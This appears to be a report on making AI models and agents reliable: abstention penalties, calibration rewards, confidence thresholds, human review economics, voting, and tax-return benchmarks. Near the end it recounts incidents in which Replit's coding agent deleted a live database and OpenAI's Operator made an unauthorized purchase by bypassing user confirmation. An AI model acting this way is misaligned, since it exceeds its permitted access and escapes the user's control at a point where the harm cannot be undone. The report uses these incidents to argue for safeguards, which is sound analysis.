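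When t is 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should give it. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should abstain. The 2025 paper misprints the penalty as 2, but the *Nature* paper correctly gives it as 3.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
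|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.50 |

Some school exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalized wrong answers for the same reason. Stating the penalty also lets one model do well at every threshold, by guessing when mistakes carry no penalty and abstaining when the penalty is high. If the penalty is hidden, a model that often abstains and one that usually guesses will each win on some tests, depending on the penalty the graders had in mind.

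Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice, compares the answers and abstains if they disagree. This reduced errors but also accuracy, so ordinary scoring discouraged its use. When the questions stated a penalty, the method improved all four models' scores at every penalty level. With no penalty, there was no reason to abstain, so the model picked the better of its two answers.

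Without the method, all four models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. Their total scores were negative at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right.

Later papers have mostly worked on putting the proposal into practice. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) argues that training with one fixed penalty teaches a model to apply one confidence threshold to every question. A model trained with a penalty of 3, for example, would use the same 75% threshold for a pub quiz and a medical question. The paper proposes a new training method because an earlier attempt to train models on thresholds stated in the prompt did not make them behave differently at different thresholds. *I-CALM* (2026) leaves the model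 unchanged and states the payoffs for answering and abstaining in the prompt, so a company could try it on a model it cannot train.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" is crude, because some errors are much worse than others. It is especially crude for agents, whose output may contain hundreds of facts and figures.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

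A penalty teaches a model when to answer, but a user may also want to know how sure it is. Reinforcement learning that rewards only success can't teach a model to report this accurately. Suppose a model gives the same right answer twice, once with 60% confidence and once with 99%. Both attempts earn 1 point, and both would have earned 0 if the answer had been wrong. The stated confidence never affects the reward, so the model has no incentive to make it more accurate.

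Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a second term to the reward. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), gives a model 1 point for a right answer and subtracts the squared difference between its stated confidence and the outcome. If the answer has a chance p of being right and the model states a confidence of q, the expected reward is

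p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)².

For any given answer, the reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, the probability that the answer is right. If p is 0.7, stating 70% earns 0.49 on average, stating 90% earns 0.45, and stating 100% earns 0.40. A model that states its true chance of being right earns p² on average, which grows with p, so the reward also favors choosing the answer most likely to be right.

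The first term is essential because, with the calibration term alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. Under RLCR, that strategy earns a reward of 0, while an honest attempt with even a small chance of success earns more on average.

Not every proper scoring rule can replace the Brier term. If Damani and colleagues had used the logarithmic score from pretraining, a model that had a 30% chance of success and reported 30% confidence would have had an expected reward of −0.31 (0.30 for correctness minus a penalty of 0.61). A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would have earned 0, so the model would have learned to fail on purpose at hard questions. The Brier score avoids this because its penalty never exceeds 1 point.

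Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which normally require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the training would include questions with too little evidence. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other question sets. For comparison, they trained one model only to answer correctly and a second model to estimate whether the first was right.

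| | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | AUROC on HotpotQA | Calibration error on other sets | AUROC on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same, with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

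The model rewarded only for right answers got 37% of the HotpotQA questions wrong. Its calibration error and Brier score were both 0.37 and its AUROC was 0.50, the same scores it would get by stating 100% confidence in every answer. Its calibration error was lower than the pretrained model's only because it was right more often. On the other datasets, where its accuracy hardly improved, its calibration got worse.

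RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on familiar questions with almost no loss of accuracy. The gain in discrimination was more modest. Assigning every HotpotQA answer a confidence of 62%, the model's average accuracy, would give a Brier score of 0.24, and RLCR's was 0.21. On unfamiliar questions, its calibration error of 0.21 was less than half that of the model rewarded only for correct answers, but still large. Its confidence in contradictory answers to the same question also sometimes added up to more than 100%.

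Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the ordinary model to write out its doubts before stating its confidence reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the RLCR model to skip this written analysis raised its error from 0.03 to 0.09 but shortened its outputs by more than half. Users could therefore accept slightly worse calibration to save computing costs.

In a second experiment, on mathematics, RLCR reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. The separate confidence model was equally well calibrated and had better discrimination, with an AUROC of 0.78 against RLCR's 0.67. A version of RLCR first trained on 500 example analyses also reached 0.78, but its accuracy on unrelated questions was 44%, compared with 51% for ordinary RLCR.

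### Scoring each step of an agent's work

An agent needs to predict whether a whole run will succeed, often many steps before the outcome is known. Ashutosh Hathidara of SAP adapted the Brier reward to this problem in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*. At every step, the agent chose an action and stated its confidence that the run would succeed. Training compared each stated confidence with the final outcome, so the agent lost points for high confidence at any step of a failed run. Because the outcome served as the label, nobody had to judge whether each step was right.

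The agent, Qwen2.5-7B, worked in three simulated text environments: household tasks in ALFWorld, adventure games in TextWorld and online shopping in WebShop. In the first experiment, Hathidara trained the agent on recordings of earlier runs and tested it on others it had not seen. This table gives AUROC for the agent's confidence and for a simple predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output.

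| | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence before training | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Confidence after training | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Step number and output length alone | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Trained confidence, after removing their effect | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

The AUROC of the agent's confidence rose from near chance in all three environments, but in two of them the simple predictor still did better than the trained agent. Successful runs end when the task is done, while failing runs tend to continue, so a late step is more likely to belong to a failure. An agent can therefore raise its AUROC by becoming less confident as a run gets longer. The last row shows that the trained agent had learned more than this, especially in WebShop.

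Hathidara tried six forms of the confidence reward in WebShop, and all gave an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.88. Rewarding only task success gave 0.56. Even a form that isn't a proper scoring rule did about as well as the Brier score. But AUROC doesn't measure calibration, so the choice of rule may still matter.

In the second experiment, the agent learned from its own live runs in ALFWorld, with six attempts at each task. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the reward, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Much of this gain came from learning that success was rare. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs, and the agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Always estimating 5.7% would have given a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054.

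The agent's confidence after training was still useful for deciding early which runs to trust. Among the first three steps across all runs, the 10% with the highest confidence led to success 56% to 66% of the time, compared with 49% before training. Hathidara traced the gain to knowledge about the tasks. In one check before training, the agent gave a confidence of exactly 50% at the first step of all 64 tasks. After training, its first estimates ranked the tasks better than chance.

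The agent did not get better at telling which of several attempts at the same ALFWorld task would succeed. AUROC for those comparisons was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, a difference chance could easily produce. In TextWorld it improved over the first few steps, but the gain disappeared over the full run. Such confidence could help a company decide which jobs to keep away from an agent, but not which runs of the same job to check.

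A check with a 14-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld also showed an improvement, with AUROC rising from 0.70 to 0.73, but the sample was small. Neither Hathidara nor Damani's team tested their rewards on a model close to frontier size, or on work as long and varied as a professional's.

### Frontier models and the cost of abstaining

Some benchmarks now count wrong answers against a model, as Kalai and colleagues recommend. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), from the testing company Artificial Analysis, contains factual questions in fields including law, health, business and software engineering. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so abstaining neither raises nor lowers the score. This is the penalty of 1 in the table above, so answering is worthwhile when a model is more than 50% confident.

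The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate. Of the questions a model did not get right, this is the share it answered wrongly instead of abstaining or answering in part. A model that never answers would score 0%, so the rate means little without the model's accuracy.

In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a revised version launched in October, different models had the highest accuracy and the highest main score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate, at 68%, and had a main score of 46. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest main score, at 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. The other figures in this table are calculated from those four.

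| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | about 59% |
| Wrong | about 22% | about 5% |
| Partly answered or not attempted | about 10% | about 37% |
| Hallucination rate | about 69% | 11% |
| Share right, of answers marked right or wrong | about 76% | about 93% |

Because Gemini 4 Carbon is cautious, its users get about nine fewer right answers and about 17 fewer wrong ones in every 100 questions. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. For brainstorming, Fable 5.1 could be the better choice. With a penalty of 9 for each wrong answer, Gemini 4 Carbon's total score would still be positive if it gave the same answers, while Fable 5.1's would be far below zero.

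Google's Gemini 4 Argon had an even lower hallucination rate, at 4%, but did not reach the top three on the main score, which implies that it answered fewer than half the questions correctly. Very few of its answers were wrong, but users would need another source for more than half their questions.

The leading models have improved since spring. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis reported a highest accuracy of 57%, for GPT-5.5, and a lowest hallucination rate of 17%, for xAI's Grok 4.20. The highest accuracy is now 68%, and this rise probably understates the progress because the revision removed questions that had become too easy. The hallucination rates are harder to compare because they depend on which questions remain.

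AA-Omniscience tests what a model can recall, while an agent can often look a fact up. Searching reduces how often an agent has to guess, but if a search finds nothing and the grading is simply right or wrong, guessing still scores better than admitting that the answer is missing. Skipping one question on the benchmark also doesn't affect the next. In a long task, later steps may need the missing fact, so an agent that abstains may have to stop and leave the rest of the work to a person.

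## When an agent should act, ask or hand over

An agent that has finished a piece of work can deliver it, ask the user a question first, or hand the case to a person. The best choice depends on how likely an error is, how much harm it would do, and how much time and effort a check would take.

### The expected-cost rule

Suppose a result has a probability p of being right, an error costs L dollars, and a review costs c dollars. Suppose also, for now, that the reviewer finds and corrects every error. Accepting the result unchecked has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L, while reviewing it costs c. A company should therefore accept it unchecked only if

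(1 − p) × L < c, which is the same as p > 1 − c/L.

In an invented example, an error costs a company $2,000, a review costs $60, and the agent is right 90% of the time. The company can skip a review only when the chance of error is below 60/2,000, or 3%. If the agent has the same confidence in every result, the company has to treat each one as having a 10% chance of being wrong. Leaving a result unchecked then has an expected cost of $200, so the company has to review them all at $60 each.

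Now suppose the agent can sort its results, marking 80% of them as safe. Of those, 99% are right, compared with only 54% of the rest, so its overall accuracy is still 90% (0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 54%). A result marked safe has an expected error cost of $20, so the company accepts it and reviews only the others, at $60 each. The average cost per result falls to 0.8 × $20 + 0.2 × $60 = $28, and reviewers check a fifth as many results.

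If a reviewer catches only a share d of the errors, a review is worth its price only when d × (1 − p) × L is greater than c. Suppose the reviewer misses one error in five. Checking every result then costs $60 per result for the review plus 0.2 × 0.1 × $2,000 = $40 for missed errors, or $100 in total. If the reviewer checks only the doubtful results, each of those costs $60 plus 0.2 × 0.46 × $2,000 = $184, or $244 in total, but the average over all results is about $65.

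| Average cost per result (invented figures) | Reviewer misses nothing | Reviewer misses one error in five |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything unchecked | $200 | $200 |
| Review everything | $60 | $100 |
| Accept the results marked safe, review the rest | $28 | $65 |

Higher accuracy without sorting saves much less. If the agent's accuracy rose from 90% to 96% but its confidence stayed the same for every result, an unchecked result would cost $80 on average, and the company would still have to review all of them. The agent would need 98.6% accuracy to match the $28 without sorting. The company's labor savings therefore depend on discrimination, at least until accuracy is close to perfect.

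The p in the rule is the actual chance that a result is right, which may differ from the confidence the agent states. If only 95% of the results marked safe were right, accepting them would cost an average of $100 each, more than reviewing them. A company can estimate the actual rate by checking a random sample of the results marked safe. If it finds no errors in a sample of 100, it can conclude with 95% confidence that no more than about 3% of all results marked safe are wrong.

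### Risk and coverage

A company picks a confidence threshold, accepts the results above it and reviews those below. Coverage is the share of results it accepts unchecked, and risk is the share of those that are wrong. A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the threshold moves. In the invented example, the agent with equal confidence in everything has a risk of 10% at any coverage. The agent that sorts its results has a risk of 1% up to a coverage of 80%, then the risk climbs to 10% as the company starts accepting doubtful results. The area under the curve, where lower is better, is 0.10 for the first agent and about 0.02 for the second.

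Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, a study from the data company Scale AI, drew these curves for 16 agents that each audited 750 hospital cases. In one type of case, the agent had to work out from the patient's record whether someone in intensive care had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It chose one of four verdicts and stated its confidence. The researchers set each agent's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. They did not send the doubtful cases to real clinicians but assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right. The reliability of the agent and its reviewers together is then

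coverage × accuracy of the accepted results + (1 − coverage) × 0.9.

Without review, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to demonstrate a combined reliability of at least 76%, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Sonnet 5's confidence was better at separating its correct answers from its wrong ones (AUROC of 0.68 against 0.60). Even with less review, Sonnet 5 ended up more reliable on the test cases (85.6% against 82.8%). Across the 16 agents, accuracy and AUROC had almost no correlation, so a buyer can't infer from an accuracy ranking how much review an agent will need.

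However, the amount of review needed to meet a single target is a noisy measure, because some agents use very few confidence values. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five, and only reviewing every case would meet the target. Qwen-3.7-Plus had the best AUROC but needed almost twice as much review as MiniMax-M3, which was equally accurate, because Qwen's nearest available threshold overshot the target by 11 points.

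By the formula, about 16% of the audits accepted from Sonnet 5 and 22% of those accepted from GPT-5.4 were still wrong. The invented costs above allow an error rate of 3%, so a person would have to review all the accepted audits. None of the 16 agents had an AUROC above 0.71, compared with 0.90 for the sorting in the invented example.

If reviewers are assumed to get 90% of cases right, no threshold can bring the combined system above 90%. Once the target reached 85%, every agent needed review of more than 90% of its cases. Agents with better discrimination, meaning their confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones, can rely on weaker reviewers. Sonnet 5 would still have met the 76% target if reviewers had got only 68% of its doubtful cases right, whereas GPT-5.4 needed them to get 81% right.

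### Asking before acting

Asking a question can cost less than a review if the doubt comes from one missing fact. Suppose each doubtful result in the invented example depends on a fact the customer can supply at a cost of $10, and the answer raises the chance of success from 54% to 99%. Asking and then accepting the result costs $10 + $20 = $30, half the price of a review. If the agent lacks the skill for the job, an answer won't help, and the agent should hand the case over.

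An agent's confidence midway through a run doesn't predict the outcome well, so it is a poor basis for deciding when the agent should ask a question. A company can instead decide in advance which actions need approval, such as any payment or deletion. Testing such a rule takes more work than testing a threshold on finished results. Chatrath and colleagues could try many thresholds on the same saved runs because a review at the end doesn't change what the agent has done. A question during the run can affect what the agent does next, so the company has to run the agent again to test each rule.

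### Voting over several runs

Running the agent three times and taking the majority result is an obvious way to check without a person. If each run is right with probability p and the runs are independent, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

Agent B has an 80% chance of success on every task. A majority vote of three runs raises that to about 90% (0.512 + 0.384), and a vote of five raises it to 94%. Agent A always fails the same 20 tasks, so more runs don't help it. If an agent gets a task right only 30% of the time and makes the same mistake whenever it fails, a vote of three lowers its success rate to 22%.

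Disagreement between runs is also a useful warning. If agent B's wrong runs all reach the same wrong result, its three runs agree on 52% of tasks, and the agreed result is right 98.5% of the time. That is above the 97% threshold in the invented example, so the company could accept those results unchecked and review the rest. Agent A's runs always agree, so their agreement doesn't help the company tell right results from wrong ones.

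A vote across runs helps more when more of the error is random. On Li and colleagues' business tasks, Kimi-K3 had more to gain from a vote than GPT-6 Astra, because GPT-6 Astra had far more tasks that it failed in every run.

Voting also has practical limits. Three runs of a booking agent will make three bookings unless each run works on its own copy of the database. Software can easily find the majority among three totals, but three correct versions of a long document may differ in every paragraph, so there may be no majority to find.

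### Asking a second model

Different models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%, but voting could not identify it.

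A standard formula shows how quickly shared mistakes reduce the value of extra opinions. If n models have errors with an average correlation of ρ, together they provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten models that they used as judges of other models' answers. The formula gives 10/2.89, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. With that correlation, even an unlimited number would be worth fewer than five. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a still stronger overlap among nine models from seven families, and the panel did not do meaningfully better than its best member.

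Better models, or models of different kinds, may still make the same errors. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialized decision models as graders, and the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Hossain and colleagues suggest measuring the overlap on a small set of cases with known answers before relying on a panel.

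Models are more useful when each one searches for errors and a person reviews everything they find. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single system found 71 and the worst found 30, but together the systems found 93. A majority vote would have discarded any error that only one or two systems noticed. Pooling also produces more false alarms, which Litvak did not count.

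Detection rates in similar tests vary widely. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the two best systems found 61% and 71% of the errors planted in astrophysics papers, and 77% and 81% of those in machine learning papers. Two open models trained to review machine learning papers found less than 3% of the errors in either field. The checker in *To Err Is Human* (2025) found 60% of 90 planted mistakes. People also examined 316 problems it had reported in real papers and found that 83% were genuine.

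Whether detection of this quality saves any labor depends on the costs. In the invented example, suppose the agent can't sort its results, and the company reviews only those that a second model flags. Suppose five out of six flags are genuine and human reviewers miss nothing. If the second model catches 80% of the errors, it flags about 10 results in 100, and 2.2% of the unflagged ones are wrong. The company can accept these because the error rate is below its 3% limit. The average cost then falls from $60 to about $46 plus the price of the model. If the second model catches only 60% of the errors, 4.3% of the unflagged results are wrong, and the company has to review everything. To meet the limit, the second model must catch about 73% of the errors, which is in the middle of the range that these studies found for good systems.

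Missing information is especially hard for a second model to notice. In Litvak's test, all seven errors that every system missed were deletions from the papers. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found the same weakness in models that checked AI-written clinical notes. More votes and rewritten prompts changed how readily the models flagged errors but did not make them good at finding omissions. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that in legal work no reader can find a missing precedent from the document alone, because nothing in it points to the gap, so the reviewer has to repeat the research.

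A company can also ask the same model to check its own answers, with mixed results. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested a self-check as a way to choose which 80% of a small Qwen model's answers to keep. On a set of science questions, 27% of the kept answers were wrong, compared with 37% when the researchers ranked answers by the model's word probabilities. On questions designed around common misconceptions, the self-check reduced the error rate only from 44% to 40%, and a different way of combining the word probabilities did better.

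Handing a doubtful case to another model helps only if that model does better on the case. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), a small model working alone was right 92.7% of the time. Passing its least certain 10% of answers to Google's larger Gemma 4 31B gave 93.4% accuracy, but the paper has no margin of error for the difference and so does not claim a gain. Passing on half of its answers lowered accuracy to 87.7%, because Gemma was weaker on this task.

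### Fixed software rules

Ordinary software can check conditions that must always hold, such as that a refund doesn't exceed what the customer paid or that the two sides of a ledger entry are equal. These checks take almost no computing power and give the same answer every time. The errors they miss are also largely unrelated to those the model misses, so they can catch mistakes that a second model would repeat. In the airline tasks, for example, a program could recalculate many charges and refunds from the booking and the fare rules.

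Rule-based checks catch only the errors that someone foresaw and wrote a rule for. A refund of the right amount to the wrong customer passes a check on amounts, and a ledger entry can balance but still be in the wrong account. Rules work best on the parts of a job that have one correct form, which leaves the parts that need judgment to a model or a person.

A rule can also prevent an action instead of checking it afterwards. The company can limit the agent's daily spending or deny it permission to delete records. A prohibition in the agent's instructions is weaker, because it works only if the agent follows it.

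### Human reviewers

People are usually the last check on an agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that AI coding assistants spread widely despite being unreliable because programmers review the code before using it. They argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable if nobody checks its work.

This assumes that the reviewers notice the errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* describes a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. In the invented example, a reviewer who catches a quarter of the errors prevents an average loss of $50 per result but costs $60. Without review, the company still loses $200 per result on average, so it shouldn't give this job to the agent.

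One reason for missed errors is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions that the AI was simulated and was wrong on 12 of the last 40 images, so the figures can't be applied to ordinary practice.

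More recent work with language models suggests that people don't correct this tendency on their own. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. Depending on the group, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the accurate assistant 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%.

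The questions were so hard that students in a preliminary test did no better than guessing, so the participants had little knowledge with which to judge the assistant's arguments. A professional would know more, but one who approves an agent's work and never hears whether it was right is in the same position as the group without feedback. In the experiments, participants' trust also began high and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes.

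The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, likewise reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify.

A false belief about accuracy can lead a reviewer to skip checks. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model reviewed financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When the researchers told it the true rate, it looked up source figures in all 40 reviews and let no wrong figure through. When they told it the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Whenever the model looked up a line that exposed the error, it corrected the figure.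 This isn't evidence about people, but the expected-cost rule predicts the same behavior from any reviewer who thinks errors are rare.

Other studies found less over-trust. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four used experts on familiar tasks, while five of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the result. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the American public with members of the US Military Academy and classified only 9.0% of cases in one group and 3.9% in the other as following incorrect AI advice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a hospital trial, found no detectable difference between notes by physicians who had received an AI assessment and notes by physicians who had not. The trial looked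 for signs of copying and did not test how physicians respond to wrong advice.

Over-trust is therefore a real risk, and its size depends on the reviewer and the task. Experts doing familiar work seem less prone to it, although the radiologists and the physicians in Biro's study were also experts.

### Polished output and missing cues

A reviewer who can't check everything looks for signs of trouble, such as a gap in a form or a colleague's remark that a figure seemed odd. The Accounting Today opinion piece *The AI revolution in accounting is real so is the new risk* argues that AI output removes these cues. An audit memo invented by AI looks exactly like a sound one and comes without the warning a junior auditor would give when unsure.

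The argument is plausible but has little direct evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the same concern about fluent, assured language and notes that none of the studies it found had tested that concern. Jones and colleagues offer indirect support, having found that conversations with an AI persuaded people far more than a bare statement of the answer did. But a conversation also contains reasons, so polished language may not explain the difference.

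If cues are missing, the company can supply others. Confidence that tends to be higher when the agent is right than when it is wrong would help, and so would links from each figure to its source, which make checking easier. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarizing research on automation, reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer also helps, but the agent then saves less labor because people do much of the work themselves.

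Reviewers also need to see some unflagged work. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on payments in SNAP, the American food assistance program. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions reached their target by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 25 reached it by combining this with ordinary review. These numbers come from assumptions, not real reviews. Checking a random sample of unflagged cases also gives reviewers the feedback that Jones's participants needed.

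### Severity and reversibility

The calculations so far assume that every error costs $2,000. If an error costs only $50, a $60 review is never worthwhile. If it costs $200,000, the company can accept an error rate of only 0.03%, and it would need about 10,000 results without a single error to show that an agent meets that standard. A company won't have such a record for a new agent, so it has to restrict what the agent can do or require approval for each action that could cause such an error. An average can also hide a loss that the company could not survive, so Chatrath and colleagues let users set a separate limit on the chance of a severe failure.

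Being able to undo an error can change the decision as much as higher accuracy does. Suppose the company notices a share r of errors in time and can reverse each of them for k dollars. The expected cost of an error is then

r × k + (1 − r) × L.

If the company catches nine errors out of ten and reverses each for $50, an error costs 0.9 × $50 + 0.1 × $2,000 = $245 on average. At 90% accuracy, a result that nobody reviews in advance therefore costs an average of $24.50, compared with $28 with sorting. This is a reason to let an agent prepare drafts freely, or work on a copy of the data, and to require review only at the step that makes a change permanent.

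Three incidents show what happens when this last step has no effective control. In one, in July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live company database during a run, so a confidence threshold on finished work would not have helped. A block on deletions would have prevented it, and a tested backup would have reduced the damage.

The second involved Operator, a web-browsing agent from OpenAI. According to Rabanser and colleagues, it made an unauthorized purchase and bypassed the step where the user was supposed to confirm. A rule that the agent must ask first is therefore dependable only if the payment software enforces it.

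Such a purchase may be hard to reverse. Aaron Painter, who heads the identity-verification company Nametag, says in Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* that banks treat an agent's purchase as authorized by the customer. He advises giving the agent read-only access, or a separate account with a limited balance. A $200 balance caps the direct loss at $200, so a review that costs $60 is worthwhile only if the chance of error is above 30%.

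In the third incident, according to Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?*, an employee of a large American retailer used AI to automate customer emails. One mistake in the instructions led the system to send false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 people in under six hours, and thousands of them contacted customer service. The account does not name the retailer, and it comes from a vice president of Teramind, which sells employee-monitoring software and so benefits from such stories.

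The expected-cost rule, applied to each email separately, would probably have let all of them go out unchecked, because one wrong message does too little harm to justify a review. But the errors were not independent. When one faulty instruction can spoil every message, a review should be weighed against the harm from the whole batch. The review could also have been short, because any few of the false messages would have revealed the problem. If the system had paused after the first 50 emails until someone had read a handful of them, the mistake could have reached 50 customers instead of 18,000.

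## Preparing tax returns

Many lines on a tax return depend on earlier ones, and most lines have only one correct figure. An agent can therefore get nearly every line right and still produce a return that is unfit to file.

### The parts of the job

*TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) divides tax filing into collecting documents, entering their contents into tax software and calculating the return. To file a return alone, an agent has to gather facts such as wages, bank interest and children's dates of birth, and notice when one is missing. It also has to decide which rules apply, for example whether a family qualifies for a credit. It then calculates the lines in order and sends the return to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, in a fixed electronic format.

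A wrong choice of tax rule is harder to find than a wrong sum, because repeating the arithmetic may show that every sum on the return is correct.

### One wrong decision on a small return

Suppose an unmarried worker earned $47,900 from two jobs in 2024 and paid most of the costs of the home she shared with her young son. She can file as head of household, which gives her a larger deduction and lower tax than filing as single. The agent reads her two wage statements, never asks who lives with her, and files her as single.

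The $3,000 of withheld tax is invented, and the example omits credits for her son for brevity. The other figures follow the 2024 rules and tax table that Bock and colleagues reproduce.

| | Correct (head of household) | Wrong (single) |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | $47,900 | $47,900 |
| Standard deduction | $21,900 | $14,600 |
| Taxable income | $26,000 | $33,300 |
| Tax | $2,792 | $3,767 |
| Tax already withheld | $3,000 | $3,000 |
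| Refund | $208 | $0 |
| Still to pay | $0 | $767 |

One decision changed five of the seven amounts and turned a refund into a bill, costing her $975. On a real return she could also lose the credits for her son. The arithmetic in the wrong column is correct, so someone would have to ask about her household to find the error.

### The starting point in 2025

In July 2025, Bock and colleagues at Column Tax published a test of four models on 51 fairly simple federal returns for 2024. Column Tax builds tax calculation software, so it benefits from evidence that models need such software. The models received every necessary fact in an organized form, so they only had to choose the rules and calculate. A return counted as correct if all of its most important lines matched the expected figures exactly.

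The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 32% of the returns right, and Claude Opus 4 got 27%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on about 81% of individual lines. Allowing an error of up to $5 per line raised its share of correct returns to 52%.

Most of that difference came from one mistake. For taxable incomes below $100,000, the IRS requires taxpayers to look up their tax in a table that treats all incomes within a $50 band alike. For a head of household with $26,000 of taxable income, Opus 4 applied the tax rates directly:

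$16,550 × 10% + $9,450 × 12% = $2,789.

The tax table lists $2,792 for incomes from $26,000 to $26,050, which is the tax on the middle of the band. An error of $3 does little harm, but under the strict score it counts the same as an error of $3,000.

Other errors were more serious. Models often misjudged who qualifies for the Child Tax Credit or the Earned Income Tax Credit. In one return, Gemini 2.5 Flash used a poverty line of $15,060 instead of $14,580 when calculating a health insurance credit. It made further mistakes on that form and carried the wrong result into the main return.

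### Current models on similar returns

Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, ran current models on the benchmark's returns for the 2025 tax year.

| | Returns fully correct, no web search | Returns fully correct, with web search | Lines correct, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 38% | 66% | 88.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% | 89.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% | 84.4% |

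The percentages fit a set of 50 returns, so the difference between GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 with web search is a single return.

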